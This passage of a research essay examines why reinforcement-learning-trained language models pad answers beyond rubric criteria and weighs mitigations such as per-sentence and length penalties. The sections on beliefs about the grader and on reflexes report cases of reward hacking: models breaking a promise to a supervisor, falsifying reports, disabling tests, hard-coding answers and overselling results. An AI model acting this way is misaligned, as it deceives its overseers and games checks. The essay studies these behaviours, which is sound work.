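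If a criterion requires a playful style, the first mention of a goblin may help to meet it, and only later mentions would be surplus. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression that is only weakly tied to what the passage needs to communicate. By that definition, frequency alone doesn't make an expression a tic, and the right comparison is with writing for a similar purpose and audience. Repeated mentions of goblins aren't a tic in a story about goblins, but a stream of goblin metaphors in programming advice probably is.

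Outsiders can't trace the cause of most verbal tics in this way. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies models' overuse of emphatic self-correction, reviews research by Juzek and Ward on why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of choosing tokens or the original training text was responsible. Their comparisons were consistent with training on human preferences playing a role, but they left the question open. OpenAI could investigate further because it had the rewards, the training answers and the data for the next model.

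## Experiments that separate the explanations

The four explanations make different predictions about surplus text when researchers change the grader, the reward, the prompt or the model's beliefs.

| Explanation | An exact grader in training | A charge for surplus in training | The prompt changes to "at most" | The model gets a new belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Only a margin for variation in the policy's own output | A smaller margin | The policy stops short of the limit | Surplus follows the belief if the model reasons about the grader |
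| Free additions | Surplus where other criteria reward additions | Little surplus | Answers fill the space up to the limit | No change |
| Judge errors | No surplus | Little, if the charge exceeds the undeserved credit | Surplus continues if it is a habit | No change, unless the model aims at the judge |
| Credit assignment | Surplus where it accompanies passes | Little surplus | The habit breaks the limit | No change |

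The first two changes apply during training, while the last two apply to a finished policy, with no further reward. The "at most" change is applied to a finished policy because, if a policy were trained on upper limits from the start, every failing answer would be over the limit, and training would push its counts down whichever explanation is right. Testing a policy that learned under "at least" can show whether it responds to the limit or merely has a habit of repeating.

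Penalizing extra content does the least to separate the explanations, because a large enough penalty discourages extra content whatever its cause. The existing tests also penalize the wrong thing. The runs described earlier, which shortened the length limit or added a criterion, changed the penalty on the whole answer rather than on each additional warning.

### Exact checkers and planted errors

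The answer with the looping keywords came from training with exact checks, but its prompt also had a length requirement. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a program to check the final number, and deliberately added errors to the program's verdicts. Some errors were random, while others passed any answer with a particular feature. The table shows the percentage of new sums that the trained models got right.

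| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Half of correct answers fail at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Wrong answers within 10% of the true value pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Any answer containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any answer containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did much less damage than errors the policy could learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same pattern in a survey of 58 studies. If a wrong answer passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a correct one fails with probability $\rho^-$, a correct answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

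$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that random noise mainly changes how fast a policy learns, as long as $J$ is above zero, but there are exceptions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model trained with 40% of the questions' rewards flipped scored 72.0 on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 without noise, while a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped.

Random noise doesn't test hedging, because its errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If 20% of correct answers fail at random, an answer with three warnings fails as often as an answer with one. A second warning adds nothing to the chance of a pass, whereas it adds 0.16 under the judge that overlooks each warning separately. That judge's errors depend on the text, so Egashira and colleagues would class them as systematic. Answer length in the random-noise runs would therefore provide little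 evidence about hedging against oversights.

Adding noise to the grader could help show the role of chance in credit assignment. Without noise, a group of eight correct answers all pass, so the group provides no training signal. If 20% of correct answers fail at random, about 83% of such groups contain both passes and failures, and the resulting updates are unrelated to quality. Surplus should then vary more between runs without rising on average. Gupta and Joshi compile results on accuracy, reward and exploitation of the grader, but not on length or repetition.

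The best evidence that repetition can persist under an exact check comes from 51 further runs by Egashira and colleagues. In these runs, any answer containing a particular three-word phrase passed. One of the phrases was "reason step by", which appears in the instructions that accompany every sum. The model trained on it stopped solving the sums. In the printed excerpt, it copies the instructions at least five times and is still copying them at the end.

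The first copy of the phrase had already earned the full reward. A program searched for the phrase, so no judge could have overlooked it, and there was no minimum length. Hedging can explain why the policy wrote the phrase once, but not why it repeated it. Credit assignment fits better, because training reinforced the entire looping answer. Language models also tend to continue a loop once they have started one, and this reward gave the policy no reason to stop.

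It is a single example, and the phrase was a planted loophole rather than something a user wanted. Rewarding a phrase also doesn't always lead to repetition. With "Certainly", the printed answer uses the word once, at the start, and then solves the sum. With "to the result", the model used the phrase at addition steps, where it belongs. Egashira and colleagues observed that the policies learned a way of answering associated with the rewarded phrase. With "python", the policies wrote code and invented its output. Whether a reward for one mention produces fifty may therefore depend on the kind of answer the phrase usually appears in.

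Training doesn't always find a phrase that guarantees a pass. Another of the phrases, "Let me verify", guaranteed one, but it occurred in 5.9% of the untrained model's answers, usually in poorer ones. The trained policy solved the sums without it, and 89% of its answers were correct. Egashira and colleagues found that rare phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. A policy that had learned what the grader rewarded would have kept the phrase.

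The undeserved credit also has to be fairly reliable. When "python" earned a pass half the time, the policies stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Judges that occasionally credit a stock phrase may therefore have little effect when a correct answer earns the reward every time. The effect could be larger in medicine, where a policy can add the phrase without giving up a correct answer.

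Egashira and colleagues also graded some training steps with the exact program and the rest with the faulty one. Using the exact program for one step in ten was enough to restore most of the accuracy lost to "Certainly", but the policies generally kept the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. Such an answer satisfies both graders. The exact program neither rewards nor penalizes the trigger, so the steps it grades don't remove it.

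Faulty judges can also make answers shorter. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to pass answers that began that way. With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When a judge passes an empty answer, the policy gets no extra reward for writing more.

So overshooting doesn't require an unreliable grader, though the evidence is one clear example rather than a count of cases. The longer medical answers under the weaker judge, described earlier, suggest that grader errors can add to the overshooting. It is still unknown how much would remain under an exact grader.

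### Upper limits, lower limits and ranges

With the random model of word counts, we can calculate precisely what hedging predicts for each kind of limit. The table shows the average number of uses a policy would need.

| Criterion | Average uses under hedging | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least five | About 12 | 99.2% |
| At most nine | About 4, or fewer | 99.2% |
| Between five and nine | About 7 | 66% |

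A policy with a fixed habit of repetition would write about twelve in all three cases. When the criterion is a range, hedging moves the count toward the middle, but about a third of the answers still fail, so the policy can improve further only by controlling its count better.

No published test covers all three kinds of keyword limit, but one covers all three kinds of length limit. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models 360 tasks, including questions, summaries, reasoning problems and stories. Each task came with ten length targets, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three wordings ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). The models date from 2025 or earlier.

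Their results can show whether models respond to the direction of a limit. For "equal to", Zhang and colleagues report the average size of the deviation without its direction, but their score penalises shortfalls more heavily than excess. If $d$ is the deviation as a fraction of the target, the score is

$$100\,e^{-2d}\ \text{for an excess},\qquad 100\,e^{-5d}\ \text{for a shortfall}$$

An answer that is 20% too long scores 67, and one that is 20% too short scores 37. When told to write answers "equal to 512 words", GPT-4o missed the target by an average of 20% and scored 66.5, which suggests that most of its answers were too long. The results for the other models below suggest the same, except for o3-mini, whose score of 78.9 suggests a mixture of answers that were too long and too short.

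| Model | "Equal to 512 words": average deviation | "At most 512 words": average excess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 3% |
| o1-mini | 34% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 5% |

When the length given was an upper limit instead of an exact target, the excess fell by roughly half for o1-mini and by more than four-fifths for most of the other models. The models evidently distinguish a maximum from an exact target. This counts against a fixed habit of writing long answers, which would have produced about the same excess in both cases.

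One exception is Suri-I-ORPO, which its developers trained to write long texts. It exceeded a limit of "at most 16 words" by an average of 1,838%, or nearly 300 words. Its score of 53.6 implies that at most about half of its answers kept to the limit, so the others must have been very long. A habit from training seems to have carried over to prompts that forbid it. The training method was not pass/fail, so this shows only that a model can break an explicit limit out of habit.

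The results don't show whether the models left a safety margin. Zhang and colleagues set the deviation to zero whenever an answer met an upper or lower limit, because all such answers comply equally well. For "at least 512 words", an answer of 520 words and one of 5,000 both have a deviation of zero. This is a fair way to score compliance, but it discards the size of the margin, which is what hedging predicts. The word counts of the individual answers would show it.

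Results for long minimum lengths mostly show a lack of ability. For minimums of up to 512 words, 23 of the 26 models scored above 90 on "at least" instructions. At 8,192 words, 18 scored below 40, so they fell well short of the minimum. Zhang and colleagues think one cause is that models can't accurately track how many words they have written. That is a good reason for a model to aim above the minimum, but the model may be unable to check whether it has left a margin.

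Egashira and colleagues came closest to testing ranges. In their training runs, a wrong answer passed if its length fell within a chosen interval, so a policy could have earned full reward by writing nonsense of the right length. In most runs, fewer than 30% of the wrong answers fell in the interval, and training was just slower. For some wider intervals, the share reached about half. The easiest intervals to exploit were near 300, roughly the length that answers reached under normal training anyway. The policies didn't learn to aim for the middle of a range, but solving the sum earned the same reward, so training put little pressure on them to do so.

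Models adjust the length of their answers depending on whether a limit is a minimum or a maximum. A hedging policy would do this, but so would any model that follows its instructions. The distance between the answer and the limit would separate the two explanations, but nobody has measured it for keywords or disclaimers.

### Beliefs about the grader

A policy that tries to satisfy the grader should change its behaviour when it learns that the grader rewards something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests this on four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

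Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers might not work, because the model may doubt the claim or recognise that it is being tested. The researchers therefore changed its beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described what the grader rewarded but didn't show AI systems acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

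They taught two copies of each checkpoint opposite beliefs. One learned, for instance, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. The other learned the reverse. Setting the grader against another authority is necessary because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the model's sensitivity to the grader is

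$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure useful when a habit is already very common or very rare. The researchers repeated the procedure for three choices of coding style and for every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European Union laws. This required 36 further training runs per checkpoint.

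On average across fourteen coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority opposed it. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents. The preference for the grader rose clearly on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises. The rise was smaller, and the evidence mixed, on a test with moral dilemmas and on one with longer programming exercises.

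The largest effects were on honesty. In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Belief: grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Belief: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done | Sensitivity $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
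| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning from them that the grader wanted the task done. When it believed the opposite, the rate fell to 9%, which would not have happened if breaking the promise were a fixed habit. The result was similar in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

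Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training was weak. The method also showed a large change in a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Averaged over the three pairings with the grader, the gap in how often the model used one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

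The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. In some more complex settings, the models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them, so a small effect there doesn't prove that they ignore the grader. None of the measured behaviour adds unneeded text the way a third disclaimer does. The choice of quotation marks, for example, is between two equally good options. The results make it plausible that some overshooting in heavily trained models is aimed at a grader, but they don't measure how much.

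### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

In August 2026, writers on AI safety debated whether training mainly gives models reflexes or a flexible pursuit of reward. A model with a reflex keeps acting on it even after learning that the reflex no longer serves a purpose, while a model that pursues reward changes its methods when its evidence about the reward changes.

One argument for reflexes is that current models often keep their annoying verbal habits even when users ask them to stop. A model may explain accurately why a phrase doesn't impress a user, then use it again in its next answer. If it were trying to please the user, it would adapt. On this view, the habits form because stock phrases can satisfy the judges used in training on almost any prompt. The model then gains nothing by working out what each judge rewards, so it learns a fixed routine.

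Those who hold this view accept the o3 results and agree that the same models can pursue reward. They also think that recent models which broke into outside systems during tests were pursuing a score. But they claim that this behaviour depends on whether the setting looks like training, as a task with a clear goal and an automatic score does. In a conversation about how to design a program, which doesn't look like training, they expect the model to keep the skills it learned and drop most of the score-chasing.

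Critics answer that this relies too much on one person's experience, and that models regularly cheat in ordinary programming work. They regard the o3 experiment as direct evidence that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. They also doubt that good behaviour in open-ended work shows that there is no grader, since developers commonly use models to grade such work against rubrics that models wrote. They find it reasonable to say that the pursuit of reward depends on context, but they consider this claim much weaker than the original argument seemed to be.

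Both sides cite an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who finds current models fairly misaligned in practice. Greenblatt describes models that oversell their results, avoid hard parts of a task and sometimes cheat, despite attempts to prevent it. The critics take this as evidence that the problem reaches everyday work, while the other side sees reflexes, because the models keep behaving this way even when they can see that the user dislikes it.

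Persistence after a user objects can't separate the two explanations, because the user isn't the grader. A model trying to satisfy an imagined grader that likes confident summaries would ignore the objection, just as a model acting on reflex would. The two would behave differently only if the model's belief about the grader changed. Unlike a user's complaint, the documents in the o3 experiment change that belief.

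Long, unsupervised runs could also explain Greenblatt's experience. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks, and reports that overselling tends to appear late in such runs. Most people give shorter tasks and correct the model as it works. One programmer in the debate left an agent to work until several hundred tests passed, and later found that it had disabled 15 of them and hard-coded answers for 10 others. Long, unsupervised runs also tend to be scored automatically, so these reports can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of working for a long time without supervision.

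An Anthropic experiment with Claude Fable 5 comes closest to testing surplus habits directly. As Højmark and colleagues note, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, which changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The changes were mostly superficial. The model showed less of certain stylistic and presentational habits that the graders encouraged, some of which were not obviously desirable. Making the training tasks look more like real use also reduced some habits, but it weakened the representation only modestly, so other causes must be involved.

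This links some presentation habits to the model's representation of being graded, but doesn't show that the model infers what the grader wants. The representation might trigger those habits as a reflex, without any such inference. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the representation of being graded fixed while changing the preferences the model attributes to the grader. Both explanations could be right, since reflexes might produce stock disclaimers while deliberate targeting produces elaborate attempts to pass a test.

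### A crossed experiment

One experiment could vary the judge's errors, the penalty for doing more than the criterion asks, and the model's belief about the grader. Each prompt would ask a health question and give the exact wording of a warning that the answer must contain at least once. A program could then count the copies without error, and the criterion would set no minimum length that rewards padding.

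Training would use three graders. The exact grader passes any answer with at least one copy of the warning. The forgetful grader does the same but misses each copy with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The credulous grader works like the exact one but also passes answers that contain only a claim that the warning is included. Each grader would be used with no penalty for extra copies and with a penalty of 0.05 per extra copy. That makes six conditions, and three runs of each would give 18 policies.

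Hedging gives a definite prediction for the number of copies:

| Grader | Extra copies free | Extra copies cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | One | One |
| Forgetful | About three | Two |
| Credulous | One | One |

The forgetful grader's figures come from the earlier example of a judge that notices 80% of warnings. If the policies trained with the exact grader also wrote three copies when copies were free, neither hedging nor judge errors could be the reason. Credit assignment would be the most likely explanation, unless the untrained model already repeated itself. With the credulous grader, the judge explanation predicts more claims of compliance, even in answers that already contain the warning. Adding a hidden list of other criteria to half of the prompts would show whether free additions make the answers broader.

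The experiment should use a version of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, with the same update settings in every condition. With that division, the size of the penalty would hardly matter in groups where every answer passes.

After training, the researchers would make two copies of each policy and use invented documents to teach them opposite beliefs. One copy would learn that the grader likes repeated warnings and users want a single one, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies still wrote three warnings, the repetition would be a reflex. If one wrote three and the other wrote one, the repetition would depend on the belief. An intermediate result would show how much each contributes.

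If the model didn't respond, the documents might simply not have worked. To test for this, the same documents should include a preference about something harmless, such as British or American spelling, and the model should be one already known to follow the grader on such choices. If the spelling changed but the number of warnings didn't, the repetition would very likely be a reflex.

The 18 original policies could then answer new prompts that allow at most one copy of the warning. A policy that had learned to guard against the forgetful grader by following the instructions closely would write one copy or none, while a policy that repeats the warning out of habit would still write three.

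## Ways to reduce overshooting and what they cost

In the crossed experiment, a program can penalize extra copies of a warning because the prompt fixes the warning's wording. Most surplus text has no fixed wording, so a developer must either find it in each answer or penalize something that tends to accompany it, such as length. Other methods change what the criteria require, what the judge accepts, or when training stops.

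### A charge for each surplus sentence

FORK, a reward that Ryu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, uses the rubric to find the surplus in an answer. The judge first grades the answer as usual, which gives its coverage. A language model then splits the answer into sentences and discards greetings, headings and transitions. For each criterion, one unit of credit is divided equally among the sentences that help to meet it, so a sentence that helps with several criteria gets a share from each.

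The judge then sets a threshold, the least credit that makes a sentence necessary, which is lower for a question that calls for a long list than for one that a few points would answer. It also marks each sentence as factually correct or not. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage, $C$:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}$$

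With $\beta=1$ the two count equally, and a larger $\beta$ favours coverage.

The judge's instructions also include a step that isn't in the paper's formulas. From the sentences above the threshold, the judge removes any that adds nothing to an earlier one. In the bleach example, the credits alone can't distinguish the two warnings, but this step would probably remove the one beside the cleaning step, because the instructions count a repeat under another heading as a duplicate. A hurried reader would then lose a useful warning.

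Suppose an answer about ibuprofen has one sentence on bleeding, one on paracetamol, and three copies of a disclaimer telling the reader to ask a doctor first. Every sentence is correct, and the criteria are the earlier ones without the pitfall, weighted 0.7, 0.3 and 1.0. Each copy of the disclaimer gets a third of a unit, and all five sentences pass a threshold of 0.25. The judge then removes the second and third copies as duplicates. Three of the five sentences count, so precision is 0.6 and the reward is 0.75.

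| Copies of the disclaimer | Coverage reward | FORK, threshold 0.25 | FORK, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

With a threshold of 0.5, all three copies of the disclaimer fall below it, including the one the reader needs, so the answer scores lower than one with no disclaimer. An answer with a single copy still scores highest under either threshold.

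The penalty also outweighs the gain from hedging in this example. If the judge notices each copy with probability 0.8, the average reward is 0.91 with one copy and 0.84 with two. Under the coverage reward, the second copy would raise the average from 0.90 to 0.98.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's medical prompts and had GPT-5.4 compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The table also includes three alternatives. The first adds the two general criteria described earlier, against unnecessary content and errors. The second, OnlineRubrics, adds new criteria at every training step by comparing the current model's answers with the untrained model's. The third replaces the rubric score with the judge's overall preference between the current model's answer and the untrained model's. Lengths are in characters, and the last column gives wins on HealthBench.

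| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Wins | Length | HealthBench wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Coverage, two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

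Adding the two general criteria did little. FORK's charge, unlike theirs, rises with every unnecessary sentence.

The difference shows in one printed pair of answers to a question about whether allergies cause coughing and which medicine would help. The coverage-trained policy answers, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts again. It lists the antihistamine cetirizine in four places before the excerpt breaks off. The FORK policy answers once, but it still tells the reader four times to consult a professional, and only the last reminder includes the symptoms that make a visit urgent.

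With $\beta=1$, the policy trained with FORK lost about a quarter of the coverage that ordinary rubric training had gained. With $\beta=1.25$, it kept all of that gain and still wrote answers less than half as long, though its precision fell from 53.2 to 49.0. On ResearchQA, a test of questions from many research fields, coverage was 58.9 with FORK and 64.4 with the ordinary reward. FORK's medical answers were still 45% longer than the untrained model's, and the judge rated them less concise.

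Grading also takes more work, because besides grading coverage, the grading model has to split the answer, match its sentences to criteria, set a threshold and check facts. To test how well it identifies unnecessary sentences, the researchers deleted the ones it flagged from 40 of the untrained model's answers. Coverage hardly fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. But this test measures usefulness by the same rubric, so it can't detect the loss of a helpful sentence that matches no criterion.

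The policy may also find loopholes. Greetings and headings don't count because the first step discards them, and a long sentence counts the same as a short one. When the researchers tried a simpler version of the method that counted lines instead of sentences, answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters, possibly because the policy was packing more text into each line.

FORK's advantage over its rivals depends on the evaluating judge's instructions. With one set of instructions, FORK won 68.0% of its comparisons, while the simpler version, which asks the judge directly whether each sentence is necessary, won 44.0%. With a second set, FORK won 84.8% and the simpler version 84.6%. The case for per-sentence penalties is therefore stronger than the case for FORK's way of dividing credit.

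### A charge for length

Penalizing length takes much less work than penalizing surplus sentences, because nobody has to decide which ones those are. But it penalizes an explanation the reader needs as much as a third disclaimer of the same length.

Some medical tests now adjust their scores this way. HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for clinicians' questions, deducts about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 (*MDIA*, 2026). The adjustment can change how much a model seems to have improved. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, but it also lengthened the model's answers from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. The adjustment reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

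No penalty size is obviously right. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, the MeditronFO model gained 10.0 points before the penalty and 6.0 after it. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a penalty 2.7 times as large on those conversations, which would turn MeditronFO's gain into a slight loss.

These adjustments apply to evaluation. If a developer used the lower length penalty in training, a warning of 100 characters would reduce the reward by about 0.003. In the ibuprofen rubric with all four criteria, a second warning about bleeding adds about 0.039 to the average reward, a third adds 0.008 and a fourth adds 0.0015. Only the fourth adds less than the penalty takes away, so the policy would still do best with three warnings, two of them surplus. A penalty that halves a model's measured gain may therefore be too small to stop hedging.

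Length penalties during training limit how much answers grow. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a penalty, answers lengthened rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the two grew together and the answers stayed shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), length grew without limit when the researchers removed the penalty, but under plain GRPO, answers shrank to almost nothing.

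*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) deals with something close to hedging by repetition. The model names the emotions in a video, and the score ignores synonyms, so listing more words costs nothing and raises the chance of a match. The researchers tried multiplying the reward by a factor that falls once the answer is longer than the reference. If $n$ is the answer's length and $m$ the reference's, the three versions are

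$$\frac{1}{n-m+1},\qquad \frac{m}{n},\qquad \frac{\log m}{\log n}$$

When an answer has six words and the reference has three, the reward falls to 25%, 50% or 61% of its value. This works because a reference list shows how long an answer should be, which a rubric doesn't.

A penalty that is too high removes content the answer needs. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) gives the basic reason. If accuracy depends on length $L$ and each token costs $\lambda$, the policy maximises

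$$\operatorname{Acc}(L)-\lambda L$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, reward is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly $\lambda$ to accuracy. More text would still improve the answer at that point, so the policy stops too early. The paper proposes rewarding length at first, then gradually introducing the penalty once accuracy has had time to rise.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, subtracting 0.005 from the reward for each token. After 50 updates, the model's written reasoning had shrunk from an average of 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the drop in accuracy.

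*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compares length penalties of different strengths and finds that stronger ones lose more accuracy for the same reduction in length. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that compression training always ended in collapse if it went on long enough, with the model giving wrong answers immediately and without reasoning. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute to this, because it magnifies even a tiny length penalty when every answer in a group is correct.

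With a hard length limit, the policy learns nothing from a difficult prompt when all sixteen answers exceed the limit, because none earns a reward. In *DLER* (2025), training therefore concentrated on easy prompts, and answers settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. Filtering out prompts that were too easy or too hard reduced the problem.

These four experiments concern reasoning, where each step can affect the result, so they probably overstate the risk of removing a third disclaimer. But short medical answers can also omit needed content. Among 525 answers from the multi-agent system that *MDIA* describes, those under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out points the rubric required. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. As noted earlier, longer answers to the same question often score higher because they cover more criteria,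 and a length penalty reduces the net reward for that coverage.

One design limits the damage by penalizing length only in answers that succeed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies no penalty to an agent's turn until it passes 2,000 tokens. The penalty then rises to 0.1 at about 5,000 tokens and never exceeds 0.2. If a success scores 1, even a very long one keeps at least 0.8, so the agent can't gain by failing briefly. This fits the definition of overshooting well, because the penalty applies only to answers that have met their criterion, but it doesn't identify which part of a successful answer is surplus.

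### A bonus for answering the question

Pyatkin and colleagues dealt with the flower answer's neglect of the actual question by adding a reward model, which scores how well the answer serves the whole prompt. If $V$ is the reward from the exact checks and $S$ is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

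The threshold of 7 was close to the reward model's average score. An answer gets the bonus only if it satisfies at least one constraint, and the bonus is the same for a score of 12 as for a score of 7.1. This gives the policy less incentive to exploit the reward model's preferences, which in older reward models included a preference for longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
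|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Exact checks only | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Exact checks and gate | 31.6 | 86.1 | 30 |

The gate recovered most of the loss on general requests, but the policy kept less than half of its improvement on IFEval and about a quarter on IFBench. This may be because, if each constraint is worth one point, crossing the quality threshold raises the score by more (1.5 points) than meeting another constraint. An answer that meets one constraint and reads well earns 2 points, more than the 1.5 for an answer that meets two and reads badly. A smaller bonus might preserve more of the improvement in constraint following.

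The gated run also differed in using eight answers per prompt and stopping after 1,100 steps, so the gate may not account for the whole difference. Pyatkin and colleagues also did not count keywords. The gate should discourage an answer made entirely of repeated words, but an answer that solves the problem and then repeats "interview" twenty times might still score above 7.

### Criteria against padding

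The simplest change to a rubric is to add criteria against known faults. According to Ryu et al., Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF) added criteria against excessive and off-topic content to every checklist after its models began to write long preambles. He et al. used a similar criterion against self-evaluation, such as "All instructions are followed", with better results than general criteria against padding have had. This may be because a judge can recognise self-evaluation more easily. An answer can leave out such sentences entirely, whereas almost any long answer is padded to some degree.

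A negative criterion can affect the score more if it acts as a veto, as in *V-Rubrics*. In the ibuprofen rubric, failing the pitfall criterion would then reduce the score to zero instead of lowering it by 0.9/2.9, or 0.31. But with a veto on padding, one wrong verdict from the judge would give a good answer a zero. The veto would also create a new threshold, and text beyond it would again bring no further penalty.

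Updating the rubric during training, as OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu do, can catch faults that nobody listed in advance. DR Tulu's new criteria can penalize undesirable behaviour as well as reward useful content. In the comparison above, OnlineRubrics reached the highest coverage of any method but shortened answers by only 5%. New criteria for useful content will raise the reward for adding text, even if a few others penalize faults.

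Another approach is to write criteria that better distinguish between very good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that policies over-optimise a reward mainly because it can't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones. They write criteria by comparing strong and varied answers, and report that this substantially reduces over-optimisation. Such criteria could reward brevity if the best answers are shorter, but if the best answers are also the longest, the comparison would probably produce criteria that require more content.

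Rubric training doesn't have to make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer fell from 683 tokens before training to 364 after training with the paper's rubrics, 425 with rubrics that people wrote, and 601 with one fixed set of criteria for every prompt. The paper still recommends checking for repetitive or templated answers, because a low average length can hide them.

### Dropping criteria at random

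A policy can learn a habit, such as opening every answer with a summary, if some criterion rewards it at every step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) make such rewards less reliable by randomly leaving out part of each rubric at every training step. All sixteen answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

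They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every twenty steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the trained model's answers to questions from a different test. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the eight-billion-parameter model, with the later scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, later | Science, best | Science, later |
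|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the later decline more than it raises the best score. With 60% dropout in medicine, the policy did slightly worse than with none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer described a good answer. The smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) gained nothing in medicine from 50% dropout. Each result comes from one run.

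Yang and colleagues explain the effect through the noise that dropout adds. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the verdict on answer $i$ minus the group's average verdict. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's advantage before normalisation is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

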